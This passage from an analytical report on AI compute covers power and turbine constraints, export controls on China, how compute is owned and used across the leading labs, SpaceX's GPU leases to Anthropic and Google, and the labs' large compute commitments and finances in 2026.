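Generating equipment is a small part of the cost. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently bought commitments for 1.7 GW of large gas generators for $3.4 billion. At that price, 2.6 GW would cost $5.2 billion, while a million chips at Colossus 2's cost per chip would cost about $81 billion, including the site.

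### Grid connections, turbines and permits

Grid supply can lag months behind the chips, as it did at Colossus 1. The Tennessee Valley Authority's board has to approve any firm supply of more than 100 MW. It approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, two months after the cluster opened, and the power arrived in May 2025 through a new substation. The board approved up to 150 MW more in February 2026. xAI paid about $35 million for the first substation and recovers the money through rebates on its electricity bill. That sum was trivial for a company building a multi-billion-dollar cluster, but waiting for the power would have left its chips idle for months.

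xAI used gas turbines to avoid that wait. Measured AI reports that Colossus 2 and the neighbouring Colossus 3 run entirely without the grid, and that a joint venture with Solaris rents xAI up to about 900 MW of turbines. SpaceX also agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion. Each of the turbines at Colossus 1 generates 16.5 MW, so a 2.6 GW site would need about 158 of them, plus spares.

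Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas power for US data centres, enough for 68 such sites. Much of it may never run, because turbine makers can't expand quickly either. GE Vernova, one of the largest, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 GW, or four years of output at its planned rate of 20 GW a year. Developers in a hurry therefore choose smaller machines. Simple turbines and engines make up 80 per cent of the on-site capacity planned for Anthropic, although they pollute more per unit of electricity than large modern plants.

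Permits and local opposition are harder to overcome with money. xAI faces a federal lawsuit under the Clean Air Act over its gas plant in Mississippi. The US Department of Justice has intervened to keep the plant running, citing classified military work at Colossus 2 and 3. Few developers can expect such help. Data Center Watch, a research project on local opposition, found in 2025 that residents and officials had blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion. A rich developer can choose another site but loses time by doing so.

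For the largest companies, power still seems less scarce than chips. In January 2026, TSMC said that its cloud customers had planned their power five or six years earlier and that wafers were now the main bottleneck (StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In October it said that demand exceeded supply even after it allowed for customers' finances and electricity. TSMC wants investors to believe in that demand, but Chiam and colleagues reached the same conclusion about silicon. A newcomer that didn't reserve power years ago may be offered chips but lack the electricity to run them.

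### When all the chips pause together

Synchronous training makes a site's power use swing, because the chips all draw full power while they calculate and much less while they wait for an exchange of data. Meta's Llama 3 paper reported swings of tens of megawatts with only 16,384 GPUs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, warns that regular swings can damage the grid if they match its critical frequencies.

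Suppose the computing equipment at the million-chip site works on one run with 20-second steps, and its power draw falls by 40 per cent for the last two seconds of each step. The site's demand then falls by 860 MW and recovers three times a minute. A large grid spreads such a change over hundreds of generators. At a site without a grid connection, a few dozen turbines have to absorb all of it, and they can't raise or lower their output that fast.

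Operators can reduce swings in power use in several ways. Software can run useless calculations on waiting chips to keep their power use steady, which would raise the electricity bill by about 4 per cent in this example. The chips can also limit how quickly their power use rises and falls. NVIDIA builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks and reports that the storage and these limits together cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30 per cent.

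Batteries can smooth the rest, as Tesla's Megapacks do for xAI. Each two-second drop in the example involves only about 480 kilowatt-hours, roughly what seven electric cars store, so the batteries need high power but little capacity. A failure that stops the run for three minutes involves 43,000 kilowatt-hours. Money can solve these engineering problems fairly quickly, though Meta's power-smoothing system added to the stall in its large test. Groups of chips that train independently would also help, because they wouldn't all pause at once.

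### China and the legal limit

Chinese companies have capital and ample electricity, but US law restricts which chips they can buy. The United States has controlled exports of advanced accelerators to China since 2022 and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. The new controls then effectively closed that market. The US government can relax its rules, as it did when it decided to license sales of NVIDIA's H200.

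Chinese developers could still rent NVIDIA chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

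China's domestic chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Colossus 1 had when it opened in September 2024, so by this measure the site is about two years behind. It lags because Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA and its best ones do less arithmetic per watt, not because of electricity.

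The developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched part of it on (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At Colossus 2's efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would supply almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Z.ai's site will supply much less, because its chips are less efficient and part of the power goes to cooling. James mentions several clusters of 10,000 chips, each far smaller than a single one-gigawatt cluster.

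Huawei compensates for weaker chips by joining more of them in its scale-up networks. SemiAnalysis compared its 384-chip system with NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 rack in 2025:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

The Huawei system does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic but uses 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per FLOP. A country with spare electricity can tolerate that. The large network also makes it easier to overlap the gradient exchange with computation. But the design needs more than five times as many chips per system, and China is short of chips. Better networks help Huawei make good use of the chips it produces, but they don't increase its production.

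### Which limits money removes

The limits fall into three groups by how far, and how fast, money removes them:

| Effect of money | Limits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Removes them quickly | Access to rented chips, temporary turbines, batteries for load swings | Months |
| Removes them slowly | Wafers, HBM and lasers for the whole industry, large turbines, many grid connections | Two years or more |
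| Cannot remove them | Export controls, a refused permit, the world's total output of chips in the coming year | Until governments or suppliers change course |

A single buyer can get more chips this year by taking a larger share of the supply. NVIDIA can take wafers from phone makers and Google can rent GPUs from SpaceX, but all the buyers together can't get more than the factories make. If every company spends more at once, the extra money mostly raises prices.

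Scarcity therefore helps large buyers against small ones. The big companies reserved power years ago and can sign contracts for output that won't exist until 2028, while a start-up has to rent what is left. Among the few richest buyers, scarcity has more of a levelling effect. A company that doubles its budget can't double its deliveries within a year, because its rivals already hold contracts for most of the output. TSMC won't sell to the highest bidder, and suppliers want several strong customers.

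In these conditions, ordering early is more valuable than ordering a lot. A developer that correctly predicts a shortage two years ahead and orders before it starts can gain a lead that richer rivals can't close by spending more until new factories open. If demand falls in the meantime, the order becomes a burden.

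## Have the biggest spenders kept their lead?

If scarcity rewards companies that order early, the biggest spenders should be ahead by now. Google has probably owned more AI compute than any other company since at least 2024, and its lead over Meta grew in 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models shared the top of a leading index in November 2026, rent almost all of their hardware.

### Who owned the chips and who could use them

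Epoch AI estimates compute ownership and use separately. Chips that a company rents out still count as owned by that company. A developer's use means all the working capacity available to it for research, training and serving customers, whether rented or supplied by a parent company.

A company can own far more chips than its AI laboratory uses, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows for Google. At the end of 2025 Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.42 million were operating. Half of the operating chips served Google Cloud and half served Google's other businesses. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, which comes to 46 per cent of the operating chips, or 1.58 million. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents, but its laboratory had only about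 a million because systems that recommend posts and advertisements used much of the rest.

| Date | Some of the largest owners (H100-equivalents) | Some of the largest users (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Microsoft and Meta, about 150,000 H100s each received that year | OpenAI, 103,000 |
| End of 2024 | Google, 1.4 million; Meta, 0.8 million | Google DeepMind, 0.42 million; OpenAI, 0.38 million |
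| End of 2025 | Google, 5.0 million; Meta, 2.3 million | OpenAI, 1.7 million; Google DeepMind, 1.6 million; Anthropic, 1.2 million |
| Late 2026 | Google, over 5 million; SpaceX, about 1.75 million | OpenAI, perhaps over 5 million; Anthropic, perhaps 3–4 million |

The ownership figures for 2023 come from a LessWrong post, *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, and exclude Google's TPUs. Microsoft was probably the second-largest owner in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates attributes about 21 per cent of NVIDIA's 2025 data centre revenue to Microsoft and about 13 per cent to Meta.

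The figures for late 2026 are projections. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, and Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity would more than triple. Anthropic expects to have over 3.5 GW by the end of the year, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of its stock market filing. That would be about 3 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, or 4 million at Colossus 2's. In May, Epoch AI cited some much higher forecasts, of 5–6 GW each for Anthropic and OpenAI.

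Google DeepMind could still be first. It would have about 4.7 million if Google's fleet tripled in 2026, as the world's stock did in 2025, and DeepMind kept its share of that fleet.

Estimates for all five of the largest developers are available for 2024 and 2025:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
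| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million |

OpenAI passed Google DeepMind and Anthropic passed Meta during 2025, though neither change is certain because the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports with more confidence that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and says that SpaceXAI was probably fifth. SpaceXAI was also last at the end of 2024, when it had the largest single site in the world.

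OpenAI's leads in compute were small for an industry growing this fast. At the end of 2025 it had 10 per cent more than Google DeepMind, which is less than a month's lead at fourfold annual growth. It had 46 per cent more than Anthropic, a lead of about three months, and 2.7 times as much as SpaceXAI, a lead of about nine months. Google's lead in compute ownership was larger and growing. It owned 1.6 times as much as Meta at the end of 2024 and 2.2 times as much a year later.

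### Compute and model rankings

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead equals about four months of progress. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) then reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

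This ranking fits usable compute better than ownership. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was first in usable compute, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and, in last place, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI nevertheless thought in May 2026 that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely on its own. Meta was spending heavily to catch up. SpaceXAI's Grok models had lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though its parent company owned the world's largest site by November.

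Chip ownership is a much poorer guide to which laboratories lead. Microsoft and Amazon own huge numbers of chips, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, their own AI laboratories are much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Microsoft's and Amazon's chips have contributed more to the success of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent them.

Anthropic's tie with OpenAI is harder to explain by total compute. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI spent $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. But OpenAI has many more users to serve, so the two may have been closer in research compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Downing reported an estimate that Anthropic used less than a third of its compute budget to serve customers in the first half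 of 2026. If the same was true at the end of 2025, Anthropic had at least 790,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, about 9 per cent less than OpenAI.

Compute explains Meta's position less well. Its laboratory had about 84 per cent as much compute as Anthropic, and the margins of error are wide enough that it may have had more. Meta reorganised its AI work and hired many new researchers only in 2025, so it may have needed more time. The companies also differ in staff, data and training methods, and a comparison of five developers can't separate these influences.

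Compute can be a result of success as well as a cause. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in the following months it signed large new contracts for chips, paid for by customers and investors whom a good model had attracted. A ranking by compute in late 2026 would therefore partly reflect which models had succeeded earlier.

Release timing also adds noise, because a developer can lead the index for a few weeks by releasing its model before a rival that had just as much compute. The index covers only released models, and the companies don't publish how much useful arithmetic went into training each one.

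### What SpaceX's chips rent for

A company that needs more compute can rent a competitor's chips much faster than it can build a data center. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic, and in June it agreed to rent about 110,000 to Google. Measured AI reports that these two companies and smaller customers rented more than half of the Colossus chips.

The table converts the payments into hourly prices, using 730 hours per month. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the capacity of about 280,000 H100s and that Google's GPUs have about the same capacity. Anthropic's lease also includes about 105,000 chips at Colossus 2, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

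| | Anthropic's first agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 325,000 | 110,000 |
| Payment per month | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | about 545,000 | about 280,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent-hour | $3.14 | $4.50 |

Google pays 2.2 times as much per GPU as Anthropic, but 1.4 times as much per unit of computing capacity, so newer chips explain more than half of the difference. About two-thirds of Anthropic's GPUs are in Colossus 1, which has older chips and is poorly suited to large training runs. Google also signed a month later and rented a third as many chips, which may have raised its price. The published terms don't show how much each factor contributed, or whether Google's price includes additional services.

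Both companies pay a lot by 2025 standards. SemiAnalysis surveys from that August, cited by Epoch AI, put contract prices at $1.30 per hour for an H100 and $3.96 for a GB300. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a Moody's analyst who thinks SpaceX can charge a premium because its customers need the capacity immediately. The companies are also paying for flexibility. Both agreements run until 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so SpaceX bears the risk that its customers will leave when cheaper chips become available.

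Google could also have left early if SpaceX had failed to deliver the GPUs by 30 September 2026 and then missed a one-month grace period. After 31 December, either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic has since expanded its lease. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either side can give notice on the first from January 2027, ending it by early April, and on the second from March, ending it by the end of May. Anthropic spent an average of $3.3 billion a month on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it would depend heavily on a competitor that could withdraw within months. Much of the capacity meant to replace these chips will arrive later.

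These leases can quickly change how developers rank by compute. Anthropic's first agreement added capacity equal to about 46 per cent of what it had at the end of 2025, or more than three months of growth if capacity quadruples each year. SpaceX owned about 1.75 million H100-equivalents in November, but its own developers would have about 0.9 million of these once the first Anthropic agreement and the Google lease were in full effect.

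Anthropic's second agreement could greatly reduce the share of its parent's fleet that SpaceXAI keeps. The agreement accounts for about $1.85 billion of the monthly payments, enough to rent about 220,000 GPUs, or 560,000 H100-equivalents, at Google's price. Even if Colossus 2 grew to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, as Epoch AI expects, SpaceXAI would keep only about a third of the fleet.

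In return, the Google agreement and Anthropic's first one bring SpaceX about $26 billion a year at full delivery, almost three-quarters of what Colossus 2 had cost by August. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports SpaceX's AI revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $7.56 billion. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) attributes part of this to computing leases. SpaceX invested more than twice its AI revenue in new facilities and equipment that quarter, so the rent covers only part of its expansion.

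### Whether the leaders can keep paying

Renting spares a developer the cost of building data centres but commits it to years of payments. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) contrasts the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with its $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The landlords borrow against these commitments, so they would also be in trouble if Anthropic couldn't pay.

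Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion and run until 2045. Reported totals vary with what they include, and Forlini (2026) gave a much lower figure in October in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. About $69.8 billion of the $895 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the company's annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. But $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated, so Anthropic may never have to pay the full $895 billion.

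Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed short-term computing contracts for much of the change. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In early November Anthropic was trying to raise up to $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The full $100 billion would cover about 17 months of payments at the coming year's rate.

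OpenAI has also made large commitments, and by late 2026 it had less revenue than Anthropic to pay for them. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so the company spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI planned to spend about that much on compute alone in 2026.

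The owners are under financial pressure too, and Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow. Most of the owners, however, make large profits from other businesses.

Investors also became less willing to pay for growth. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A leading index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). When a company's share price falls, it has to sell a larger stake to pay for the same number of chips.

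A longer fall would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they rely on outside money to cover their commitments. Google could slow its purchases and still have the world's largest fleet of chips. Owning chips could then matter more than it did in 2026, especially if developers that rent them had to give some up.

### Two readings of the record

The record supports the view that usable compute still largely determines who leads. OpenAI probably had the most in 2025, Anthropic had almost as much for research and was expanding quickly, and SpaceXAI had the least of the five. On this reading, money bought a lead only when it bought access to working chips, and the developers with the best-selling models could raise the most money to rent them.

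On a more sceptical reading, owning the most hardware has not so far been enough to produce the best model. Google has had the largest stock for years without a clear lead in models. Microsoft and Amazon have mostly supplied computing power to other developers, and SpaceX built the largest site, then rented much of its capacity to rivals.

Both readings can be true while owners rent out their chips. They lead to different predictions if an owner takes its chips back, which SpaceX could begin to do early in 2027. If usable compute is decisive, SpaceXAI should approach the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index within about a year of getting its whole fleet back, and Anthropic should lose ground unless it finds replacements. That would also show that ownership is valuable, because an owner can eventually decide who uses the chips. If SpaceXAI remained far behind with several times its 2025 compute,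 staff and methods would be the better explanation.

Such a test would be fair only if SpaceXAI used its chips efficiently. At an MFU of 11 per cent, 1.75 million H100-equivalents do about as much useful arithmetic as 480,000 at 40 per cent. To settle the question, developers would have to publish the useful FLOP used to develop each leading model, including the experiments that led to it.
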